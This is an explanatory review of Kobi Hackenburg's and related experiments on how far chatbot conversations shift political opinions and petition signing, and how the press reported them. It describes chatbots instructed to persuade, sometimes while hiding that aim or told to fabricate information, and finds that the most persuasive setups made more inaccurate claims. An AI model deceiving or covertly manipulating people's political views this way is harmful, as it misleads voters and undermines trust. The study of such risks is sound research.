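# Reception and critiques of Kobi Hackenburg's AI persuasion experiments

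## What did the 2025 study find, and how was it reported?

Kobi Hackenburg is a researcher at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. Hackenburg leads large experiments on how much a conversation with a chatbot can change people's political opinions.

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, is the best known of Hackenburg's AI persuasion studies. Science published it on 4 December 2025, about five months after it appeared as a preprint. The levers are what a developer or a campaign could adjust to make a chatbot more persuasive, such as the model's size, its training, its instructions and the personal information it has about the listener. On the same day, Nature published a paper on experiments with voters in three countries. David Rand of Cornell University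 was a senior author of both papers, and most journalists covered them together.

### How the experiments worked

The levers study consists of three survey experiments, which ran from December 2024 to May 2025. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited adults in the UK through Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay. Each participant rated their agreement with a political position on a scale from 0 to 100 and explained the rating in a text box. Most then had a text conversation with one of 19 language models, ranging from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, among the most advanced commercial systems of the time. The researchers had instructed the model to persuade the participant to agree with the position. The 707 positions were balanced between left and right and covered subjects from immigration to mortgage rates.

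Each conversation lasted two to ten turns, with each turn consisting of one message from the participant and one reply. Participants could stop after two turns without losing pay, but conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. Afterwards, participants rated the same position again.

A control group also gave ratings but had no persuasive conversation. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average opinion at the end, in percentage points (pp). If people who talked to the chatbot finish at an average of 60 and the control group finishes at 50, the effect is 10pp. Everyone moving a little could produce that effect, so it does not mean that ten people in a hundred changed sides.

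The analysis compares only the final opinions of the two groups, and uses the earlier ratings to make the estimate more precise. Ben Tappin, who led the study jointly with Hackenburg, explained this after a reader queried a newsletter essay by the psychologist Tom Stafford, *Language models are persuasive* (2025), which had treated the result as a simple before-and-after change. Answers can drift when a survey asks the same question twice, and a before-and-after measure would include that drift. The control group's answers drift as well, so comparing the two groups removes it.

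### What made the chatbots more persuasive

Averaged over everything the researchers tried, the effect was 9.4pp. Some of that came from conversation as such. In two of the experiments a group of participants only read a static message, a fixed 200-word text by GPT-4o or GPT-4.5, and this moved them by 6.1pp and 6.9pp respectively. Talking to the same models was 2.94pp and 3.60pp more effective than reading their texts, which the authors report as 41% and 52% more persuasive. (The first pair of figures doesn't quite divide out, since 2.94 is 48% of 6.1. Presumably the points and the percentage come from slightly different comparisons.)

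Larger models were slightly more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues measured size by the computation used in a model's initial training, and each tenfold increase was associated with a gain of 1.59 percentage points (pp) in persuasion. The trend was clear among open models that the team had given identical conversational training. Among commercial models, the gain was only 0.32pp, with a 95% interval from −1.18 to 1.85. Companies put these models through further training, known as post-training, and do not disclose how. Post-training can have a large effect. Two versions of GPT-4o, released in August 2024 and March 2025 and believed to be the same size, differed by 3.50pp, more than the 3.19pp the trend line predicts for a hundredfold increase in computation.

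The team also post-trained models specifically to persuade. They fine-tuned open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment, but this added nothing measurable (0.26pp). They had more success with a "reward model", a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a participant's opinion would move. At every turn the chatbot produced at least 12 replies, and the participant saw only the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.32pp to the persuasive effect of open models, which started at 7.3pp, but only 0.63pp to that of commercial ones. In a small Llama model the effect rose from about 6pp to about 9pp, which is probably the source of the paper's headline figure of "as much as 51%" for post-training.

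Personal information about participants made the models only slightly more persuasive. The researchers supplied the models with participants' initial opinions and their reasons, and in some conditions with details such as age, gender and party. This increased persuasion by 0.43pp on average, and no method of personalization increased it by more than 1pp.

The instructions given to the model mattered more. The team compared eight, including storytelling, moral reframing (tying the argument to the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (drawing out the listener's views before arguing). The most effective instruction, to supply plenty of facts and evidence, produced an effect of 10.60 percentage points, compared with 8.34 for a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than the basic instruction.

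The abstract gives that gain as 27%, and such relative figures are common in the coverage. The absolute gain is 10.60 − 8.34 = 2.26 points on a 100-point scale, which is 27% of the starting effect of 8.34. Both numbers are right, but someone who hears only that a prompt made AI "27% more persuasive" may think a quarter of the public changed its mind, when average opinion moved about two and a quarter points further than it otherwise would have.

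Hackenburg and colleagues explain most of this by information density, the number of fact-checkable claims the AI makes in a conversation. Across the eight prompts, each extra claim was associated with 0.30 percentage points more persuasion. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation under the fact-heavy prompt and fewer than 10 under the others. The explanation is plausible, but the experiments never varied the number of claims on its own, and a prompt that asks for facts may also change the length and tone of the replies. The correlation between claims and persuasion is also imprecise, at 0.77 with an interval from 0.09 to 0.99. The explanation fits a later experiment in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, in which an AI restricted to human message lengths and writing speeds lost its advantage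 over coached debaters.

Finally, the authors estimated how persuasive an AI could be if someone combined the best settings. They used a machine-learning model to select the 500 conversations whose settings were predicted to be most persuasive. The effect in those conversations was 15.9 percentage points, and 26.1 percentage points among participants who initially disagreed with the position.

### The headlines and the 25 points

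Some coverage was careful. Smithsonian magazine's *Can Chatting With an A.I. Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs?* had a question as its headline and gave the prompt result as nearly 11 points against about 8, so readers could see the size of the gain. The Spokesman-Review, a newspaper in Washington State, wrote that a short conversation could shift "some people's opinions".

Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* had a different tone. Rand also used the word "shockingly" in a Cornell press release, which Waldron's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (2026) reproduces. But Rand was describing a "shockingly large" effect on candidate preferences in Canada and Poland, reported in the Nature paper, and the British experiments involved no candidates.

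The same release contains the most misleading claim in the episode. Rand said that the most persuasion-optimised model had "shifted opposition voters by a striking 25 percentage points". The paper reports a similar figure, 26.1pp in the accepted manuscript and 26.5pp in Hackenburg and colleagues' preprint. But the release had just described Trump supporters talking to a pro-Harris chatbot, so "opposition voters" suggests people who moved towards the other side's candidate. The levers study measured opinion on policy issues, and the figure covers people who initially disagreed with a particular position, whatever party they supported. It is also the result for the most persuasive combination of settings. The average condition shifted people who initially disagreed by 15.2pp.

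NBC News made a related mistake when it wrote, in a passage quoted by the blog beSpacific, that the chatbot tried to change each participant's mind "to an opposing view". The researchers chose the position regardless of what the participant thought, so some people heard arguments for something they already believed. The paper therefore reports one figure for all participants and a higher one for those who disagreed with the position.

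Ars Technica covered the training methods more closely than most outlets. In Krywko's *Researchers find what makes AI chatbots politically persuasive* (2025), Hackenburg says that the team matched GPT-4o's persuasion with "a model we trained on a laptop". This is true of the small Llama model, but it matched the older version of GPT-4o, from August 2024. Its improvement also came from the reward model, a fine-tuned GPT-4o that ran on OpenAI's servers. A campaign with only a laptop could not have copied the whole setup, although it might have trained a smaller reward model.

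### Do false claims persuade better?

Most of the alarm concerned accuracy. The Guardian's print headline for Milmo's report of 5 December 2025 was "AI sways political opinions using false facts". NBC opened its report by calling chatbots "particularly persuasive when they use inaccurate information". MIT Technology Review, as quoted in Slashdot's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters Better Than Political Ads*, reported that "the most persuasive models said the most untrue things". NBC's statement is the only one of the three about what makes a chatbot persuasive, and the only one the evidence does not support.

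Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract 466,769 claims from the conversations, and a version of the same model with web search to score each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. On a sample of messages, the scores correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. The average score was 77. The researchers counted claims that scored above 50 as accurate, a fairly lenient threshold, and 81% of the claims met it.

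Accuracy fell as persuasiveness rose. In the most persuasive configuration, 29.7% of claims were inaccurate according to the preprint (30.0% in the accepted manuscript), compared with 16.0% in the average condition. The number of claims per conversation also rose, from 5.6 to about 22. The most persuasive conversations therefore contained six or seven inaccurate claims and about sixteen accurate ones, compared with about one and five in the average conversation. Individual models showed the same pattern. For example, 62% of the March 2025 GPT-4o's claims were accurate under the fact-heavy prompt, compared with 78% under other prompts.

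These findings don't show that the inaccurate claims caused the persuasion, a possibility the researchers tested. In one arm of the second experiment, they told a large Llama model to use fabricated information. The share of inaccurate claims rose, but persuasion was 0.73 percentage points lower than with the ordinary fact-heavy prompt, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Across all conditions, the number of inaccurate claims did not predict greater persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. Consistent with this, fine-tuning on successful conversations raised accuracy by 4.89 percentage points without changing persuasion. When the papers came out, the computer scientist Daniel Gayo-Avello noted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Conversations with AI chatbots can significantly influence the direction of the vote* that neither paper claims inaccurate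 information is more persuasive.

However, the fabrication arm is weaker evidence than it looks. The instruction to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.51 percentage points, so participants in the two arms read a similar mixture of true and false claims. The comparison could therefore miss even a sizeable advantage or disadvantage for lies. The subheading of Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, that AIs are equally persuasive when truthful or lying, is closer to the findings than NBC's sentence but still a stronger claim than this test supports.

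There was also confusion about what was being called persuasive. In its press release, *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025), the London School of Economics wrote that the most persuasive arguments tend to be the least accurate. The paper compares models and prompts, not individual arguments. A prompt can make a model more persuasive and less accurate even if the inaccurate arguments are not the ones that persuade people.

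Rand attributes the errors to chatbots running out of good facts when pushed to supply more and more. They then start "grasping at straws", Rand told Scientific American. This would explain why the fact-heavy prompt lowered accuracy, but it explains less well why GPT-4.5 was about 13 percentage points less accurate than GPT-3.5, a model more than two years older.

### What other researchers made of it

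Specialists mostly accepted the measurements and disagreed about how much to worry. Lisa Argyle, a political scientist at Purdue University, wrote *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* (2025), the Perspective that Science printed alongside the paper. Argyle said that AI can be "effectively—although not extraordinarily—persuasive" and was mainly concerned about misinformation. Vargiu and Nai went further in their Nature commentary, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. They thought that conversational systems could be much more influential than conventional campaign media.

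David Broockman, who studies political campaigns at the University of California, Berkeley, found the size of the effect reassuring. NBC News Clone, a site that rewrites news reports, reports in its version of NBC's article that Broockman sees the results as evidence against the fear that AI will brainwash people, and guesses that chatbots on both sides of an issue would roughly cancel out. The levers study cannot test that guess because each participant heard only one side.

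Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University in Rome, gave the strongest warning, in comments to Science Media Centre Spain. Quattrociocchi argued that people in these experiments responded to the quantity of arguments rather than their quality, so whether a statement was true became secondary. In this view, the danger goes beyond misinformation because systems that produce plausible text without checking anything are replacing search and judgement, a change for which Quattrociocchi coined the word "Epistemia". Quattrociocchi also argued that the experiments probably underestimate the effects, because in ordinary life people meet such systems continually, often inside products they trust.

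Stafford welcomed the same result. If facts and evidence persuade better than storytelling or moral reframing, Stafford argues, then there are no magic words for changing people's minds, and chatbots have to persuade by the same means as anybody else. Stafford compares them to books, which people have been able to fill with lies for thousands of years. If chatbots turn out to be unreliable, people will stop trusting them, and they will lose their persuasive power. Stafford understates one finding, writing that the models did not unambiguously outperform a static message, when in the levers study they clearly did.

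Both readings go beyond what the data can show. Hackenburg and colleagues counted claims but did not measure how good the arguments were. A correlation between the number of claims and persuasion would appear whether people were overwhelmed by the number of claims or weighed each one and found some convincing. An experiment that held the number of claims fixed and varied their truth or relevance could separate these explanations, but the fabrication arm fell far short of that. A nine-minute conversation also provides little evidence for or against Stafford's prediction that trust will erode over years of use, or Quattrociocchi's belief that real effects are larger. Hackenburg and colleagues suspected that few people would sit through such conversations outside a paid survey.

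The philosopher Adina Roskies told Scientific American that she found it encouraging that evidence persuades people more than feelings of group membership do, but bad news that apparent facts persuade them whether or not those facts are accurate.

### The correction of February 2026

The most quoted number in the coverage was a count of responses, misreported as a count of participants. Hackenburg and colleagues' abstract originally gave "N = 76,977 participants". The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) reported nearly 77,000 UK participants, and the Guardian rounded up to nearly 80,000. A correction of 4 February 2026 clarified that the 76,977 responses came from 42,357 people. The three experiments had samples of 29,560, 27,605 and 19,812, and many people took part in more than one.

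The results therefore came from 45% fewer people than the reports implied, though the sample was still very large for research of this kind. The difference does not affect the estimated effects, because the researchers randomly assigned people to conditions in each experiment, so returning participants were no more likely to get one kind of chatbot than another. It also does not change the counts of issues, models and fact-checked claims.

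A smaller doubt concerns the participants who came back for a second experiment. Everyone received a debriefing at the end of the first, so returning participants may have been more alert to the chatbot's purpose, which could have affected how much it persuaded them. In July 2026, for *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), Rauchfleisch and Jungherr gave the levers study's fact-heavy prompt to a newer OpenAI model and had it talk to British adults about 60 of the original issues. Opinions moved by 12.6 points among people who saw no disclosure, but by only 6.3 among those who first read the chatbot's persuasive instructions. If returning participants were warier in the same way, the later experiments would understate the effect on people new to such a study.

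## Do experiments by other teams and in other countries agree?

The levers study covered only adults in the UK, so Daniel Gayo-Avello told Science Media Centre Spain that its results don't generalise directly to any other country. He listed the payment of participants as a separate limitation. The two objections need different evidence. An experiment in Poland can show whether Poles respond as Britons do, but if it recruits from an online survey panel, it only shows how Polish panel members respond. There is now fairly good evidence on whether the results hold in other countries, but much less on whether they hold for people outside survey panels, because the other teams used panels too.

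### The voter experiments

Most of the evidence from other countries comes from *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, a paper in *Nature* by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues. They tested chatbots before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. They also ran an experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. The first version of the paper covered only the American votes. According to the paper's peer review file, the team added Canada and Poland after a referee criticised the focus on the US.

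In the presidential experiment, 2,306 Americans rated their preference on a scale from 0 (strongly for Kamala Harris) to 100 (strongly for Donald Trump). Half then chose the policy issue that mattered most to them, and the other half chose a personal quality such as integrity. Participants explained their views in writing, and the researchers then randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that argued for either Harris or Trump, regardless of which candidate the person preferred. The chatbot received the written answers and could search the web. According to Nature Asia's press release *Artificial intelligence* (2025), it had instructions to be positive, respectful and fact-based. After three rounds of messages, participants rated the candidates again. The candidates were Mark Carney and Pierre Poilievre in the Canadian experiment, and Rafał Trzaskowski and Karol Nawrocki in the Polish one.

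| Experiment | Participants | Groups compared | Difference in points (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States, president | 2,306 | two opposing chatbots | 2.9 (2.0 to 3.7) |
| Canada, federal election | 1,530 | two opposing chatbots | 10.0 (7.5 to 12.6) |
| Poland, president | 2,118 | two opposing chatbots | 9.9 (6.7 to 13.2) |
| Massachusetts, strong opponents of the measure | 99 | "vote yes" chatbot and control chatbot | 14.8 (6.0 to 23.7) |
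| Massachusetts, people without strong views | 193 | two opposing chatbots | 22.7 (17.0 to 28.5) |
| Massachusetts, strong supporters | 209 | "vote no" chatbot and control chatbot | 5.6 (2.3 to 8.9) |

(The Canadian and Polish differences are for the standard prompt, which about half of the Canadians and a quarter of the Poles received.)

The candidate experiments had no control group, so each result is the difference between people who talked to opposing chatbots and combines the effects of both. In Canada, people moved 4.6 points towards Carney after talking to the pro-Carney chatbot and 5.2 points towards Poilievre after talking to the pro-Poilievre one. The Canadian gap of 10.0 points is therefore not directly comparable to the levers study's average effect of 9.4 percentage points. A single chatbot moved candidate preference by about 5 points in Canada and Poland, and by about 1.5 points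 in the US.

The press release also states that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. But according to the paper's supplement, in at least the presidential experiment, the researchers told people that the AI was neutral and that the purpose was to see how humans and AI interact. They revealed the instruction to persuade only in the debriefing. This probably made the chatbots more persuasive. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that showing people the persuasive instructions first halved the effect, and *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that ChatGPT was less persuasive in three-round conversations about economic misconceptions when people saw it as biased.

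Lin and colleagues contacted the Americans again an average of 41 days later, and 1,936 responded. About a third of the initial change in preference remained. The team estimated this by relating each person's change at the follow-up to their change straight after the conversation. This gives more statistical power than comparing the two groups, but it loses the protection of random assignment, since some people may have changed their rating for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. The team thinks this is unlikely to matter much, because only about eight minutes separated the first two ratings. Comparing the groups directly gave a similar fraction, 26%, but that is only about three quarters of a point, and the team could not distinguish it from zero.

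In all three countries, chatbots made more inaccurate claims when they argued for the right-leaning candidate. Lin and colleagues used a model from the company Perplexity to score the accuracy of statements, and the American pattern also appeared when they generated opening messages with 12 different models. A referee reasonably asked whether arguments about a candidate's character are factual claims at all. For example, Perplexity marked down the argument that Trump's tax reforms had led to strong growth, because much of the growth continued a trend from the Obama years. That argument could be called one-sided rather than false. The less accurate pro-Trump chatbot was no more persuasive than the pro-Harris one.

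### Compared with advertising

Vargiu and Nai's commentary, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, puts the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point and concludes that AI persuasion operates on a different scale. The American result supports this only weakly, and the Canadian and Polish results support it better. In the US, the pro-Harris chatbot raised the share of people intending to vote for Harris by 2.1 points, and the pro-Trump chatbot raised Trump's share by 1.4 points. These are before-and-after changes, with no control group to show how much voting intentions would have changed anyway. In text added for the referees, the researchers who ran the experiments wrote that their effects were "not that much larger" than those of traditional advertisements, particularly in the US.

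Lin and colleagues took their advertising figures from earlier experiments with other participants, but a team at Yale tested a campaign video and chatbots in the same experiment. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) showed some Americans a video of 30 to 60 seconds arguing that immigrants without legal status should qualify for in-state college tuition. Others discussed the policy with a chatbot. Compared with a placebo, the video raised the share of people in favour by 13.5 percentage points and the chatbots raised it by 20.3. These are changes in the share of people, so they aren't comparable with changes in average opinion on a 0 to 100 scale. The chatbot conversations had a median of seven turns and presumably took much longer than the video, which may account for some of their advantage.

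### Why was the American effect so small?

Lin and colleagues suggest that Americans had already heard so much about Trump, and to a lesser extent about Harris, that a few more facts made little difference. This is plausible, since someone who has followed a politician for ten years has probably heard most of the arguments, while someone asked about psychedelics may be hearing the arguments for the first time. But nobody has tested it. The team did not vary how familiar participants were with a candidate, and the country, the candidates and some of the models all changed at once. A referee proposed political polarisation and the number of parties as other possible reasons, which are also untested.

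A few results narrow the possibilities. Strong opponents of the Massachusetts measure moved by 14.8 points, so Americans are not simply harder to persuade. The subject of the conversation explains only a little. Only the Americans discussed a candidate's character, which was less persuasive than discussing policy, but the gap among Americans who discussed policy still works out at only about 3.8 points. Many Americans also started at 0 or 100 and could not move further towards their own candidate. In exploratory analyses, people who were more involved in politics moved less, which fits the familiarity explanation, although they may just hold firmer views.

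The British results look much more like those from Massachusetts than those from the presidential race. People in the levers study who initially disagreed with a position moved by 15.2 percentage points on average. That is close to the figure for strong opponents of the ballot measure, though that figure comes from only 99 people. The kind of question seems to matter more than whether respondents are British or American.

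### How far do the two papers support each other?

Hause Lin, like Rand, is an author of both papers, so their agreement is not fully independent replication. But one paper measured preferences between candidates during real election campaigns, while the other measured opinions on hundreds of policy issues outside a campaign.

Hackenburg and colleagues tested the role of facts by telling chatbots to use more of them, while Lin and colleagues told some chatbots to use none. Under Lin's instruction, the gap between the opposing chatbots fell from 10.0 to 4.2 points in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 points in Poland. These are large drops, but the prompt also told the model not to use rationality, critical thinking or reason-based persuasion. A referee for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* called the prompt "extremely lobotomizing". The drops show that a chatbot is less persuasive when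 it is barred from reasoned argument, but not that an ordinary chatbot would become more persuasive by using more facts.

Neither paper found much benefit from personalization, though the British evidence is stronger. Without personalization, the Polish gap was 1.6 points smaller, with an interval from 6.0 points smaller to 2.9 points larger, so a sizeable benefit remains possible.

Vargiu and Nai refereed the Nature paper before writing about it and the levers study. They see the levers study as broadening the Nature paper's results, and they ask who will control this ability to persuade. They want developers to be open about what they optimise models for after initial training, and they expect campaign rules to require disclosure and limit political outreach by AI. They also draw the hopeful lesson that civility and facts still matter. The evidence on civility is thin because neither team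 compared a polite chatbot with a rude one.

### Is a conversation better than a single message?

Separate teams have also found that AI can change political opinions. Bai, Voelkel and colleagues at Stanford (2025) did this with static messages alone in three experiments with 4,829 people, reported in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*. Findings differ on what a conversation adds to persuasion.

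Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that it added nothing detectable. (This is the Argyle of the Science Perspective.) In May 2024 they ran one experiment on immigration, with 1,862 Americans, and one on controversial topics in schools, with 1,819. GPT-4 tried to move people away from their initial view in one of four ways:

- a generic message
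- a message tailored to the person's background and opinions
- a six-turn conversation in which the AI argued its case
- a six-turn "motivational interview", in which the AI asked questions and drew out the person's own reasons for changing their mind

Most of these moved opinion by 2.5 to 4 percentage points relative to control groups. The tailored message and the argumentative conversation did no better than the generic message, and the motivational interview was often the weakest. Deep canvassing, which is similar to motivational interviewing, also did poorly in the levers study.

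The result for ordinary conversation conflicts with the levers study, where conversation beat reading by about 3 points or more. Argyle and colleagues calculated that they could detect differences larger than about 1.5 points, so they should have seen an advantage of that size. But their effects were generally smaller than those in the levers study, where conversation was roughly half again as persuasive as reading. If the same proportion held in their experiment, the advantage would be only 1 to 2 points, and they could have missed it.

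The designs also differ in other ways that could affect the results. Argyle and colleagues averaged three broad questions, for instance on border spending and the number of immigrants, while participants in the levers study rated the exact position the chatbot had argued for. Answers to broad questions usually shift less. GPT-4 was also older than GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, the models used for the British comparison.

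Argyle and colleagues also checked that the core argument was much the same in every condition, to isolate the effect of taking part in a discussion. Hackenburg and colleagues did not try to hold content constant, and their conversations had room for far more claims than a 200-word text. Discussion itself may do little, and conversations may persuade better when they deliver more information. Nobody has tested this directly by giving readers and people in conversations the same number of claims.

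### Does the fact-heavy prompt help newer models?

The Yale experiments are the most direct test of the levers study's main practical finding, because Chen and colleagues used the same fact-heavy prompt. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4 on 12,988 people in August 2025. In November they tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 on another 6,157 people. All these models were newer than those in the levers study, though developers have since released better ones.

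The prompt gave no overall advantage. In August it raised support for the immigration policy by 19.6 points, compared with 21.0 for a plain instruction to persuade. On the minimum wage, where the chatbots argued against an increase, the figures were 13.9 and 13.3. The November results were similar.

The prompt affected models differently, which the averages don't show. It reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 to 12.7 points and GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0, but raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 17.4 to 20.3 and, in November, Grok 4's from 10.4 to 13.7. The increases are small compared with their margins of error, so the evidence for the decreases is stronger.

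Low statistical power is not a good explanation for the lack of an overall benefit. The levers study found a relative gain of 27%, and the same gain on the immigration question in August would be nearly 6 points. The observed difference was 1.4 points in the other direction, with a margin of error of about 3 points.

Chen and colleagues suggest two reasons for the disagreement. The first is that they tested different models, which fits the variation they found. The second is that Lin and colleagues banned facts rather than asking for more of them, which may have made the chatbots worse in general. The second reason could explain the conflict with the voter experiments but not the one with the levers study, whose prompt Chen and colleagues copied. The choice of issues may also matter, since Hackenburg and colleagues averaged over hundreds of positions and the Yale team used two much-debated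 ones.

The Yale team also had GPT-5.2 rate the strategies used in 4,790 conversations. Citing explicit sources and numbers had almost no association with how much people's views shifted. Urging people to do something, such as call their representative, had the strongest association, and GPT-5 did this unusually often under the plain prompt. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the chatbot may simply have made such appeals to people who were already being persuaded. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that more facts always mean more persuasion.

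## Do the changes in opinion last, and do they lead to action?

Like most of these experiments, the levers study relied on a rating that people gave right after a conversation about one issue the researchers had assigned. Nobody observed whether they acted differently as a result.

Such a rating can overstate persuasion because of a demand effect, which occurs when participants give the answer they think the researchers want. Someone who has spent nine minutes hearing a chatbot argue for a policy, and is then asked about that policy again, can easily guess what the study is about. Random assignment does not solve the problem, because people in the control group get no such hint, so any answers the chatbot group gives to please the researchers are measured as persuasion.

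A separate problem is that people may sincerely agree at the end of a conversation, when they have just heard a dozen arguments for one side and none for the other, but return to their old opinion within a week. Even an honest rating would then be a poor guide to what they will think on election day.

虎嗅网's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026; roughly, "AI persuades by drowning you, not by understanding you"), a commentary on a Chinese business and technology site, questions whether the changes last. It responds to a news feature in Science that opened with a woman whose rating jumped from 0 to 84.7. The commentary objects that this is an immediate self-report, and that people often find something convincing at the time and think better of it later. It also criticises the experiments for lacking long-term follow-up. This was fair to Hackenburg's newest study when the commentary appeared in September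 2026, but researchers in the levers study had contacted people again after a month.

### Signing real petitions

Hackenburg's team addressed the lack of data on behaviour with two new experiments. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), chatbots tried to get British adults to sign real petitions. The 14,779 participants were recruited through Prolific, and the petitions came from organisations such as the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, Compassion in World Farming and the Woodland Trust.

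Conversations lasted about seven minutes. The researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade each participant to sign a particular petition without revealing that aim, while a control group talked to a chatbot about something neutral, such as recycling. The survey then offered everyone the petition. To sign, people had to open a separate page, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the organisation. The researchers counted only those who completed every step.

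The chatbots raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment (September 2025) and by 19.7 points in the second (March 2026). The second experiment used newer models, some new petitions and prompts written specifically to get people to act, any of which could explain the larger effect.

Donations also rose, though less impressively. In the first experiment, people gave the organisation behind the petition an average of 8p more from their bonus, which ranged from 50p to £4. They also clicked slightly more in a tedious task that earned the organisation donations, but this effect was no longer statistically significant when the team excluded a petition on child poverty.

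A signature is better evidence than a rating, because signing requires people to hand over an email address and accept a campaign's emails. But it doesn't rule out a demand effect. The chatbot had just asked people to sign and the survey then gave them the chance, so participants could sign to be obliging, just as they could raise a rating to be obliging. The team also acknowledges that these actions take little effort and may be a poor guide to more demanding ones, such as getting vaccinated.

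Another reason the signatures only partly answer the objection is that, in exploratory analyses, the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the petition, while the effect on opinions was concentrated among people who didn't. Hackenburg and colleagues compare this to political scientists' distinction between persuasion and mobilisation, or getting people who already agree to act. So the experiments show that a chatbot can get sympathisers to sign, but they provide much less evidence that people act on an opinion a chatbot has just changed, which is what matters to someone worried about the levers study.

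### Do the same methods change minds and win signatures?

The team also checked whether the chatbots that changed opinions most won the most signatures. The first experiment had 15 versions of the chatbot (five models, each with three kinds of prompt) and the second had eight (one for each persuasion strategy). The correlation between a version's effect on support for the petition and its effect on signing was 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

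The fact-heavy prompt, the winner in the levers study, shows the difference most clearly. In the first experiment it raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, against 0.07 for a random selection of other prompts, but it did no better at winning signatures (12 points against 13). In the second it was again among the best at changing opinions and came last of eight for signatures:

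| Strategy | Increase in signing (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| A combination, with the model choosing among all the techniques | 23.7 |
| Helping people plan when and how they will act | 21.2 |
| Moving from small commitments to larger ones | 20.6 |
| Facts and evidence about the issue | 16.2 |

(The other four strategies fell between the last two rows. The abstract describes all eight as beating the most effective strategy for opinions, but that strategy is one of the eight, so it can only have been seven.)

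The levers study ranks methods by how well they change opinions, so a campaign that wants signatures or donations has no good reason to adopt its ranking. But the petition experiments do not reverse that ranking. The team did not include storytelling, moral reframing or deep canvassing among the eight strategies, and did not vary model size or persuasion training in a comparable way. Facts also worked quite well, raising signing by 16 points, though not by more than other approaches did.

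Hackenburg and colleagues conclude more broadly that studies of opinion may seriously mislead people about behaviour. The correlations alone cannot support that, because they are based on only 15 conditions in the first experiment and eight in the second. By the usual formula, the 95% interval is about −0.47 to 0.55 for the first correlation, 0.05, and about −0.60 to 0.79 for the second, 0.18. These intervals are consistent with a moderate positive relationship in the first experiment and a strong one in the second. Each condition's effect is also estimated from roughly 400 to 1,000 people, and random error in these estimates pushes a correlation towards zero.

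In the team's favour, the same conditions were enough to show that the more people said they had learned from a version of the chatbot, the more it changed opinions (correlations of 0.87 and 0.85). For signing, the correlations were −0.15 and −0.16. But the strategies differed less in how many signatures they won, with only 7.5 points between best and worst, which made any correlation harder to detect. The result for the fact-heavy prompt is firmer because it rests on a direct comparison between randomly assigned groups, which the team had registered in advance for the second experiment.

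### AI against debaters and fundraisers

Even if participants inflate their ratings to please the researchers, the ratings can still show whether a chatbot persuades better than a person. Participants have much the same reason to please the researchers whoever makes the argument, so most of this demand effect should cancel out when the chatbot and the person argue for the same position.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues made that comparison in four experiments with 6,923 British participants, reported in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (2026). In the first three, people discussed one of ten policy issues by text with either a person or a chatbot and were not told which. The chatbots used the fact-heavy prompt. The human persuaders ranged from ordinary Prolific workers to debating champions, and the best experts could win up to £1,000.

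| Human persuaders | Selection and preparation | Effect on opinion (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 132 ordinary people | none | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 tournament winners | the best of 1,154 people in a four-round contest | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | at least a semi-final in a major international competition, and about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | another 8 hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |
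| 19 professional canvassers | a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters chose the ten issues themselves, and the coaching tool let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They learned the method but could not type enough claims to make full use of it. After coaching they made about 1.6 more fact-checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 percentage points, which could be chance. That is about what one would expect if claims matter as much as in the levers study, where each extra claim was associated with an increase of 0.30 percentage points.

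The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI's averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 percentage points to zero (−1.7 to 1.6). It also made fewer claims, about 12 per conversation instead of about 37.

This is good evidence that the AI's lead depends on how much it can write in the time available, but weaker evidence that the lead comes from facts, because the restriction changed length, delay and number of claims at once. Participants rated the restricted AI lower for the strength of its arguments and for how much they learned. Ratings for enjoyment and feeling understood were also lower, by about half as much.

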